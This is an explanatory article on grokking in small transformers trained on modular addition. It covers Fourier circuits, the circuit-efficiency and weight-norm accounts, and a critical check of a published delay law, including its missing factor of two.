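# Grokking on modular arithmetic: the norm-based account of memorisation, Fourier features and the length of the delay

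## What grokking on modular arithmetic looks like

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network gets nearly all of its training examples right but keeps failing on other examples, and then, often thousands of steps later, starts to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking* (2022) and named it after a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Much of the research since then has also used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. These experiments run on a single graphics card, and the experimenter knows every right answer in advance.

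### The task

Addition modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6. Add two of them and, if the total reaches 7, take 7 away: 5 + 4 makes 9, which becomes 2. There are 49 ordered pairs, so the whole subject fits in one table. Here are 24 of the answers, with the other 25 missing:

| a + b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | · | 2 | · | · | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | · | 2 | 3 | · | 5 | · | 0 |
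| **2** | 2 | · | · | 5 | · | 0 | · |
| **3** | · | 4 | · | 6 | · | 1 | · |
| **4** | 4 | · | 6 | · | 1 | · | · |
| **5** | · | 6 | · | · | 2 | 3 | · |
| **6** | · | · | 1 | 2 | 3 | · | 5 |

The experimenter trains the network on the printed cells and tests it on the blanks. Some blanks are easy, such as 3 + 6, because the answer to 6 + 3 is printed and anyone who notices that order doesn't matter can copy it. But 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are both missing, so filling them in requires the rule. The network also starts with less information than a person would, because each number is given as an arbitrary symbol and nothing in the input shows that 3 is next to 4.

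In the standard version, the modulus p is 97, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs. The model trains on a random half of them, about 4,700. A blind guess is right about 1% of the time.

The usual network is a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the kind used in language models. It turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, mixes the lists for a and b in an attention layer, passes the result through 512 hidden units, and produces a score for each of the 97 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) and *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) both use this set-up, and the second reports about 220,000 adjustable weights. Both papers share three authors with *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026),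 so agreement among the three papers is not independent replication.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Power and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network, a two-layer transformer, on a range of such tables: sums, quotients and polynomials modulo 97, and compositions of permutations of five objects. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which, leaving zero aside, is equivalent to subtraction modulo 96 for a network that sees only symbols. Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. On a plot with logarithmic time, the training curve rises early, while the held-out curve stays flat for most of the plot's width before rising.

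That run was deliberately extreme. The researchers switched off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, to show how late generalisation could begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

The time to generalise depended strongly on the amount of training data. On the permutation task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, so generalising took five to eight times as long at 25% as at 30%. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together, so there was little delay. For one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y, the networks fitted the training data but did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95%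 of the table to learn from.

Weight decay helped more than any other training variation they compared, more than halving the data needed relative to most of the others. But the division run generalised without it, which is a difficulty for any theory that attributes generalisation to weight decay alone.

### Measuring the delay

The memorisation time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy passes a set threshold, usually 99%. The grokking time, T_grok, is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes its own threshold. The grokking delay is T_grok − T_mem.

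Truong and colleagues' delay-law paper reports ten runs of the standard set-up that differed only in their random seed. T_mem was 800 steps in nine runs and 1,200 in the tenth. T_grok averaged 1,840 steps, and the mean delay was 1,000. Every individual time is a multiple of 200, so the researchers presumably checked accuracy only every 200 steps, and a delay listed as 1,000 could be anything from about 800 to 1,200.

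The delay-law paper and the first-passage paper both set the two levels at 99%. The weight-norm paper uses 99% for training but only 90% for held-out examples, and its main network has no attention layer. Held-out accuracy climbs steeply once it starts to rise, so the choice of level probably changes T_grok only modestly, but delays from different papers are not directly comparable. Delays given in epochs, or passes through the training set, can also mislead because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and saw it generalise after around 10,000 epochs. They used the whole training set at every step, so one epoch was one step. With batches of 512, as in the delay-law paper, one epoch takes nine or ten steps.

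### Many weight settings fit the same data

A network's 220,000 weights form a list of numbers, or vector, written θ. Each setting of the weights is a point in 220,000-dimensional space, and training moves that point. The squared norm V is the sum of the squares of all the weights. If a network had only two weights, 3 and 4, V would be 9 + 16 = 25. The norm is the square root of V (here 5), which is the distance from the point to the origin. Some papers report V and others report the norm. V_mem is the value of V at T_mem.

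The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Most of this work uses the cross-entropy, which converts the 97 scores into probabilities, takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, and averages over the examples. Spreading probability evenly over 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.6. The zero-loss set is the set of all θ for which L(θ) = 0.

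*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this set with a toy model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and whose only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the example perfectly, so the zero-loss set is a line. The settings (0, 2), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all lie on it, but for 3 + 4 they output 8, 3 and 7 respectively. Only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. It also has the smallest squared norm on the line, at 2, compared with 4 for (0, 2) and 34 for (5, −3).

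Something similar holds for large networks, partly because their weights can outnumber the conditions that the training data impose. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) showed that with n weights and d training examples, where n > d, the zero-loss set usually has dimension n − d. If the network has b outputs, each output of each example is a separate condition, so *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives the dimension as n − bd. The standard set-up has far too few weights for this result to apply, with 220,000 weights against about 456,000 conditions (97 outputs for each of some 4,700 examples).

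This matters less than it seems to, because the theorem concerns squared error, where each output has to equal an exact target. A network picks the right answer as long as the right score is higher than the other 96. If its weights achieve this with some margin, they still do after a small change in any direction, so the settings with 100% training accuracy fill whole regions of weight space.

Many of these settings are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes neither what the network computes nor its norm. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join such separate copies into a single connected zero-loss set. The solutions that matter for grokking agree on the training cells and differ on the blanks. Even the small table above has 7²⁵ (roughly 10²¹) ways to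 fill its 25 blanks, and only one of them is addition.

Real networks can fit wrong answers. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with those of other equations picked at random, and every network still reached 100% training accuracy in about the same time. So fitting the training data does little to constrain a network's answers to other equations. The network may have a memorising solution, which fits the examples without encoding the rule, or a Fourier solution, which computes the sum using sines and cosines.

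Under cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, because pushing the right score further above the others always lowers it a little more. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, exclude such cases from their theorem, since without weight decay the weights grow forever. The delay-law paper treats 99% accuracy as close enough to zero loss and puts the remaining loss below 0.05. That figure assumes that each wrong answer adds no more loss than a blind guess would and that each right answer adds none. Both assumptions are optimistic.

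### One step of training

The gradient g is a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its entry. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step is

new θ = (1 − ηλ) θ − η g.

The standard values are η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the first term takes 0.1% off every weight at each step. If the gradient stayed at zero, a thousand steps would shrink each weight to 37% of its original size.

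Nearly all the grokking experiments use a different rule, AdamW. It starts from Adam, the method of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, which keeps two running averages for each weight:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) g²

Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t to remove the resulting bias, which gives m̂ and v̂. The AdamW step is then

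new θ = (1 − ηλ) θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The decay term is the contribution of Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Common practice had been to add a penalty on large weights to the loss, but then Adam rescales the penalty along with everything else, and weights with large gradients shrink too little. Their own formula has 1 − λ where the one above has 1 − ηλ. PyTorch's *AdamW*, the version in a widely used software library, multiplies λ by the learning rate, and the grokking papers follow that convention. (They had better: with λ = 1, the original formula would wipe out every weight at every step.)

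The division by √v̂ changes what happens after memorisation. If the gradient for some weight holds steady at 0.5, then m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.5, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by 0.001. If the gradient instead holds steady at 0.00005, the ratio is still almost exactly 1 and the weight still moves by 0.001, whereas the gradient-descent step would be 10,000 times smaller. In general, multiplying all the gradients by a constant multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by that constant, which cancels in the ratio.

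AdamW's steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing sign, because m̂ averages out towards zero while v̂ does not. They also shrink for a while after a sudden fall in the gradient, because v̂ averages over a longer history than m̂. But a small gradient does not by itself make the steps small.

The gradient term can outweigh the decay. In most of the ten runs above, V_mem was close to 3,900, which over 220,000 weights makes a typical weight about 0.13 in size. Decay shrinks such a weight by 0.00013 per step, while the gradient term can move it by up to about 0.001. A calculation that drops the gradient term after memorisation may therefore be sound for gradient descent but wrong for AdamW. Experimenters can't simply go back to gradient descent, the easier rule, because it may fail to memorise. In the one configuration that the first-passage paper tried at the standard settings, it levelled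 off at 1.9% training accuracy, barely above chance, in a run of 20,000 steps.

The weights keep changing after T_mem, even while held-out accuracy is flat. In the 2022 division run, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. On the norm-based account, the weights are shrinking during this time from a large memorising solution towards a smaller Fourier one, and the delay lasts as long as the shrinking takes. Critics think the norm may only be changing alongside whatever causes generalisation, so the two sides disagree about what the network is doing during the plateau and what determines its length.

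## The two solutions: a memorised table and a Fourier calculation

Researchers have reverse-engineered the Fourier solution in trained networks and can write down its steps, so they understand it much better than the memorising one.

### Adding on a circle

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, going up by one means turning through an angle of 2π/p. Adding b to a means starting at the position of a and turning through an angle of 2πb/p. Turning past p − 1 leads back to 0, so the result is a + b modulo p.

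A network can store a position on the circle as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. With modulus 7, each step is 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 sits at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). The angle-addition identities turn these into the position of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

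The cosine of the summed angle is 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the sine is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°, the angle that represents 2, which is the correct answer because 5 + 4 ≡ 2 (mod 7).

The network still has to score every candidate answer c. It can use the cosine of the angle between the computed position and the position of c, which is 1 when the two coincide and lower otherwise:

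cos(2π(a + b − c)/p) = cos(2π(a + b)/p) cos(2πc/p) + sin(2π(a + b)/p) sin(2πc/p)

For each c, cos(2πc/p) and sin(2πc/p) are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step is only a weighted sum.

The steps round the circle can also be larger. At frequency k, going up by one means turning through 2πk/p, and the score becomes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). If p is prime, the right answer is still the only one that scores 1, but different wrong answers come close to it. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

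| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | **3** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Summing the scores from the three frequencies gives a lead of 3.5, or 1.17 per frequency, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another.

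The effect is much larger at realistic sizes. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and some wrong answer 0.9985, so the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands to become confident. With equal weight on each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. That is a lead of 0.48 per frequency, some 300 times the single-frequency lead. A handful of frequencies therefore gives confident answers without enormous weights.

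### Finding the circuit in a trained network

Those five frequencies come from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. They used a Fourier transform to split its weights into waves of different frequencies. The embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made substantial use of five.

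The rest of the network was also consistent with a Fourier calculation. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 behaved in a way close to quadratic expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Such expressions can include products like cos x cos y, which the angle-addition identities contain. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) explained 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million output scores.

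Waves in the weights could still be a by-product of some other calculation, so the researchers deleted parts of the network's computation and measured how the loss changed. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The researchers then tested the hidden layer, where ten directions carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

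### What changes during the plateau

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could check when during training the network had started to use them. The restricted loss measures how well the network does with only those frequencies, and the excluded loss measures how well it does on its training examples without them.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the Fourier circuit. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies for training examples it already had right. The restricted loss and the squared norm also began to fall. The test loss dropped sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the squared norm fell more steeply and the remains of the memorising solution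 disappeared. The researchers call these phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

For about 8,000 epochs the network contained both solutions, with the memorised table shrinking as the Fourier calculation grew, so the change was not a simple swap at the end of the plateau.

Held-out accuracy can stay flat while the Fourier solution develops because the network adds its scores to those from the memorising weights. On a pair outside the training set, the memorising weights still favour some arbitrary answer. If they give a wrong answer a lead of 5 and the Fourier weights give the right answer a lead of 3, the network answers incorrectly. When the leads shift to 4 and 4.5, it answers correctly, although very little has changed inside it.

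The measures depend on hindsight, since computing the restricted loss requires knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues said they had no way to predict when the transition would come.

Measurements by Truong and colleagues also suggest that the plateau network is more than a table. In their delay-law experiments, they split the output of five networks (p = 97) into frequencies and measured the energy (squared amplitude) in each. They picked out the 21 frequencies that held 99% of the energy after grokking, then calculated the share of energy outside them before and after grokking. For a random table, that share would be about 1 − 21/97, or 0.78. In the five networks, it averaged only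 0.12 before grokking, with a range from 0.095 to 0.159, and 0.0025 afterwards.

The final figure is low by construction, because the frequencies were chosen to hold 99% of the final energy, which leaves about 1% or less outside them. The 0.12 is more informative, because it means that about 88% of the energy was already at those frequencies while the network was still failing on unseen pairs.

The researchers attribute this to a built-in bias of transformers towards Fourier structure, even when memorising. It could equally be the circuit-formation phase in progress. They took readings only every 500 steps, so a plateau of about 1,000 steps contains about two, which is too few to show whether the energy was at those frequencies from the start or moved there later.

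### Why training produces waves at all

The fact that sines and cosines can add numbers doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the training data for a network with no attention layer. Each hidden unit in this network has three lists of p weights, one for the values of a, one for the values of b and one for the answers c.

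When a = 3, c is always b shifted by 3 in the training data, and every other value of a gives its own shift. Shifting a wave around a circle only moves its peaks, whereas shifting a generic pattern turns it into a different mixture of patterns, so it is natural to describe the problem in terms of waves. When the weights are small, each frequency in each hidden unit grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

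In the simplest case, where the waves in the three lists have the same size x and their peaks already line up, the equations reduce to

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay. The growth term is a square because each wave grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If x starts above λ/C it grows, and if it starts below it dies away.

Small differences at the start also become large. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wave that starts at 0.2 diverges at time 6.9. By then, one that starts at 0.15 has only reached 0.3, and one that starts at 0.09 is shrinking. In a real network the runaway growth stops much sooner, since the equation holds only for small weights. A hidden unit that does not fade to zero should thus end up with one dominant frequency, determined by its random starting weights. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most units faded towards zero,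 and the few that grew were close to single waves.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He et al., 2026) had already explained how the frequencies compete and how the peaks line up. According to Wang and colleagues, that analysis starts with the weights written as Fourier waves, whereas their own derives the waves from statistics of the data.

Weight decay acts here as a threshold that each hidden unit has to clear, rather than as a steady shrinking of the whole network. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got none of the held-out pairs right. With weight decay at λ = 0.0001, it got nearly all the held-out pairs right and still reproduced the wrong training answers, so it must have contained both a rule and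 a list of exceptions. At 0.0005 it kept the rule but lost the exceptions, and at 0.001 it failed to train.

The theory covers how features grow from small starting weights. It explains why the features are waves, but not how quickly they grow in a network that has already memorised its training examples.

### Why a memorised table should cost more

The entries in a memorised table are unrelated, so each new example requires a further adjustment of the weights, which must also leave the earlier entries intact. The Fourier circuit already gives the right answer to a new example, so it needs no change. It therefore seems natural that the table would need larger weights than the circuit, at least once the table is long.

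Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this intuition into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They treat the network as two circuits, one memorising and one generalising, whose scores add up, and call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller norm. Cross-entropy always falls as the right answer's lead grows, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce that lead. If the generalising circuit produces a given lead with a smaller norm, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The best mixture may still keep a little of the memorising circuit, depending on how scores grow with weights.

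To produce a delay, the generalising circuit must develop more slowly than the memorising one as well as being more efficient. Otherwise, the network would use it from the beginning. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, in which training could change only the strength of each. They saw grokking when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it the less efficient one, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned at the same speed, there was no delay. They don't explain why the real circuit develops slowly.

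In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built a network that cannot store an arbitrary table, because its output can only be a mixture of a few fixed Fourier functions, however wide the network is. Over 585 runs, it either learned the training and test examples together, almost at once, or failed on both. An ordinary network memorised all the same tasks and showed long delays on the harder ones. These results fit the idea of two competing solutions, but they don't show that the norm determines which one a network learns.

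### Tests of circuit efficiency

The theory's main prediction is that a memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit does not. Below some critical training set size, memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than generalising.

Varma and colleagues measured the norm needed for memorising alone by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with completely random answers, which can only be learned as a table. For generalising, they used networks trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the Fourier part. For a given score, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the size of the dataset, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat. The random seed also made a large difference, and the memorising networks with the smallest norms had smaller norms than the generalising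 ones. Generalising networks therefore tend to need a smaller norm, but this depends on the data and the seed.

They also predicted that grokking should reverse if a network that has learned addition from the whole table is trained further on a small part of it. That part contains no new examples or wrong answers, and the network already gets all of it right. Below the critical size, though, memorising the examples takes a smaller weight norm than computing the rule, so weight decay should push the network back into memorising. This happened, and the researchers call it ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. The position of the drop did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which the theory also predicts, because weight decay penalises both circuits at the same rate.

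Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account. If the only difference were that the rule is harder to learn than the table, we would not expect a network that had already learned the rule to lose it.

The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker. If the two circuits need about the same weight norm, a network might settle on a mixture of them and reach only middling accuracy on unseen pairs. The theory of Varma and colleagues allows for this outcome but does not require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy, including one, shown in detail, that reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and the researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have done the same with more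 time.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" gives its reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since Power and colleagues' division run generalised without any. It suggests that gradient descent may also favour the lower-norm circuit for reasons other than weight decay. The theory also does not explain why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### How far apart are the two norms?

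Efficiency compares the weights that two circuits need for the same scores. The delay law, which the next section derives, needs something else: the squared norm of the whole network when it memorises (V_mem) and after it has grokked (V_post). Truong and colleagues measured both for seven moduli, with weight decay λ = 1 and seven networks each:

| p | V_mem | V_post | V_mem / V_post | V_post / p |
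|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| 67 | 5,456 | 220 | 24.8 | 3.3 |
| 89 | 4,653 | 277 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| 101 | 4,112 | 291 | 14.1 | 2.9 |
| 113 | 3,645 | 390 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 7.5 | 3.4 |

The memorising network has a much larger squared norm in every case. However, V_mem can exceed the norm that a table needs, because it includes any excess weight that remained when the network reached 99% training accuracy. When Truong and colleagues varied the weight decay at p = 97, V_mem fell from about 14,800 at λ = 0.001 to about 600 at λ = 2, so a squared norm of about 600 is enough to memorise the training set. At λ = 0.1, networks that had already generalised still had a squared norm of 1,942, over three times as much. The norm falls within a run that groks, but no fixed value of the norm separates tables from Fourier circuits.

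### What the proofs establish

Truong and colleagues also set out to prove norm separation for their transformer. They conclude that the squared norms of both solutions grow in proportion to p, with a larger constant for the memorising one.

A constructed example of the Fourier solution gives each of the p symbols an embedding of length 1, so the embeddings together contribute p to the squared norm. The other layers handle only K frequencies and contribute an amount proportional to K. The total squared norm is at most (2p + 8K)C₀ for some constant C₀.

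For the memorising solution, they need a lower bound on the squared norm. They assume that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by at least γ on the training pairs, and that the layers after the embedding amplify their input by at most a factor C, where neither γ nor C depends on p. The embeddings of a and b must then have a combined length of at least γ/C, or the network couldn't produce that margin. Averaging over all symbols gives a squared norm of at least pγ²/(4C²).

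This argument doesn't depend on the network having memorised. A Fourier network also gets the training pairs right by some margin, so the same lower bound applies to it if it meets the same two assumptions. The bound then can't exceed the Fourier network's norm, so the proof can't show that memorising networks have larger norms. The paper does derive a positive lower bound on the ratio of the two norms, but separation requires a ratio above 1, which a positive bound doesn't guarantee.

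Truong and Truong (2026), who also co-wrote the delay-law paper, give a different scaling in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They put the memorising solution at order p and the Fourier solution at order K, so the ratio would grow with p. They state this scaling in a remark without proof, and their general theorem assumes the ordering of the norms. The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. Its definition gives the shortcut solution (here, memorising) the larger norm, but a later remark gives it the smaller one to explain why training reaches it first.

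The measurements better support a squared norm of order p for the Fourier solution. In the table above, V_post divided by p stays between 2.9 and 3.5, probably because even a Fourier network has to store a position for each of its p symbols. Neither paper's scaling fits the memorising networks, whose squared norm falls as p rises. Truong and colleagues attribute this to limited width, since their embeddings have only 128 dimensions and p is close to that.

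### Does the lowest norm generalise?

Even if weight decay carries a network to the smallest weights that fit its examples, those weights might encode a table. Truong and colleagues state a theorem that would rule this out for modular arithmetic. They note that every solution has a squared norm of at least some constant times K, assert that the Fourier solution matches this bound up to a constant factor, and conclude that the smallest solution must be a Fourier one. That doesn't follow, because a table could also be within a constant factor of the bound and have a smaller norm than the Fourier solution. The proof also contradicts their construction, in which the squared norm of the Fourier solution grows with p.

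In October 2026, Gu, Zhao and colleagues published a better result in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They consider the weight settings with the smallest norm among all those that give the right answer a lead of at least 1 on every training example. There may be many such settings, and they may disagree on the blanks. The researchers prove that, for modular addition and every other finite commutative group, the probability that even the worst of these settings gets nearly all the blanks right approaches 1 as the table grows. This holds for any fixed training fraction above zero.

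Whether a network generalises after memorising depends on the task. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column, as in a finished sudoku. Addition tables are Latin squares, but most Latin squares follow no rule that could be used to fill in missing cells. Gu and colleagues prove that no method that sees only the training cells can reliably complete a random Latin square, so small weights don't help there. In their experiments with 97 symbols, all 30 networks trained on addition tables with scrambled labels memorised the training cells and then generalised. The 24 networks trained on irregular Latin squares fitted their training cells but got less than 0.14% of the other cells right.

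For modular addition, there is now a proof that the lowest-norm solutions generalise, but it has limits. It applies to a simplified network with no attention layer and p² hidden units, which for p = 97 means 9,409 units where the standard transformer has 512. It also assumes a very large addition table. Varma and colleagues found that at p = 113, networks with too few training pairs go back to memorising, so the amount of data still matters at ordinary sizes. Finally, the theorem covers only the lowest-norm solutions. It implies that a memorised table with the same lead on the training examples must have a larger norm once p is large enough, but predicting the delay requires knowing how much larger, which the theorem does not give.

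## The norm account and its formula for the delay

On the norm account, the grokking delay is the time that weight decay takes to shrink the weights to a size at which the network generalises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) set out this account in *Omnigrok* and derived a formula for the delay from it. Truong and colleagues later presented a similar formula as a theorem, but their proof has several gaps.

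### Plotting the loss against the norm

Any setting of the weights has a norm, w = √V, and a direction. Liu and colleagues held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step, trained the network to find the best direction at that norm, and recorded the training and test losses. They repeated this for many values of w, which reduced a loss landscape with thousands of dimensions to two curves, training loss and test loss against w.

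Plotted against the weight norm, the training loss is shaped like an L. Below some norm w_c the network can't fit its training examples, and above it the training loss stays close to zero. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near w_c. A network that starts with a norm far above w_c can therefore fit its examples well without its weights moving far, in a region where the test loss is high. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero there, so the weights barely change except through weight decay, which slowly reduces their norm towards w_c.

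Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small student network to copy another network of the same shape from 100 examples. When the student started at half the usual norm, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. When it started at twice the usual norm, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a weight decay of 1. Across more closely spaced values of weight decay, the time to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. Large initial weights also produced delays on images, text and molecules. The molecule networks generalised late even without weight decay, which Liu and colleagues attributed to some other, implicit pressure on the weights.

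Modular addition is harder to explain, because networks grok it from ordinary initial weights. Liu and colleagues argue that the norm a network needs depends on how it represents the numbers. The later layers have to learn on the order of p cases with a good representation and p² with an arbitrary one. A starting norm that suits an arbitrary representation is then too large for a good one. In their one-layer transformer (p = 113), the norm rose while the network memorised, then dropped below its starting value as it generalised, which fits this explanation. When they started the transformer with smaller weights and held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, the delay almost disappeared.

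This is an attractive theory. It explains why the network fits its examples long before it generalises, why larger initial weights lengthen the wait, and why stronger weight decay shortens it. It also gives a number. If weight decay γ acts alone, the norm falls as w₀e^(−γt), so getting from w₀ to w_c takes a time of

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise on modular addition was proportional to 1/γ over about two orders of magnitude. Runs with some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but the same relation held for each seed.

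### Deriving the delay law

The delay law of Truong and colleagues is the same calculation in terms of training steps and the squared norm V. It starts at memorisation, with weights that fit the training data perfectly. The loss can't go below zero, so at such a point it is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Only the decay term in the update is left:

new θ = (1 − ηλ) θ

Squaring the length of both sides gives the change in V:

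new V = (1 − ηλ)² V = (1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²) V

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step multiplies V by 0.998001. If the gradient stays at zero, the same thing happens at every step, and after n steps the squared norm is (1 − ηλ)²ⁿ V_mem. Setting this equal to V_post and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(V_mem/V_post) / (−2 ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ),

since ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small.

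Halving the weight decay or the learning rate doubles the delay if the two norms stay the same. Changing the norms has much less effect. Doubling V_mem adds (ln 2)/0.002, or about 350 steps, whether it goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

Truong and colleagues also allow for random noise in the gradient, with variance up to σ². Noise pushes the weights outwards, so the norm settles at a floor instead of falling to zero. They put the floor at ησ²/λ and assume that it lies well below V_post, in which case the floor hardly affects the time.

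### A missing factor of two

The published law has ηλ where the derivation above has 2ηλ. In their proof, Truong and colleagues correctly find that V falls by a fraction 2ηλ(1 − ηλ/2) per step, then replace this with the smaller fraction ηλ. This gives a valid upper bound on V but counts only about half the shrinkage per step.

They state the law with the symbol Θ, which means "up to a constant factor", so the missing 2 does not make the Θ statement false. It does matter to anyone who wants a number of steps. In their standard runs, V_mem was about 3,900 and V_post about 300, a ratio of 13, and ln 13 is 2.565:

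| Steps after memorisation | V, shrinking by 2ηλ per step | V, shrinking by ηλ per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 500 | 1,434 | 2,365 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 1,434 |
| 1,282 | 300 | 1,081 |
| 2,564 | 23 | 300 |

The correct constant predicts a delay of about 1,280 steps and the published one about 2,560. The measured mean was 1,000.

The formula Liu and colleagues gave in 2022 has the correct constant. It uses the norm, and since ln(w₀/w_c) is half of ln(V₀/V_c), it is the same as the corrected law when time is counted in steps. The delay-law paper cites *Omnigrok* but lists no earlier quantitative formula for the delay. In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues themselves use (1 − ηλ)² and divide by 2ηλ.

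The delay-law paper's predictions for different moduli also seem to use the corrected constant, 0.002. Truong and colleagues say they calculated these predictions from the norm's observed rate of decrease, about 0.00145 per step. For p = 97 that rate would give about 1,820 steps, but they list 1,322, which is close to the 1,319 given by ln(V_mem/V_post)/0.002. All seven of their predictions match division by 0.002 to within half a per cent.

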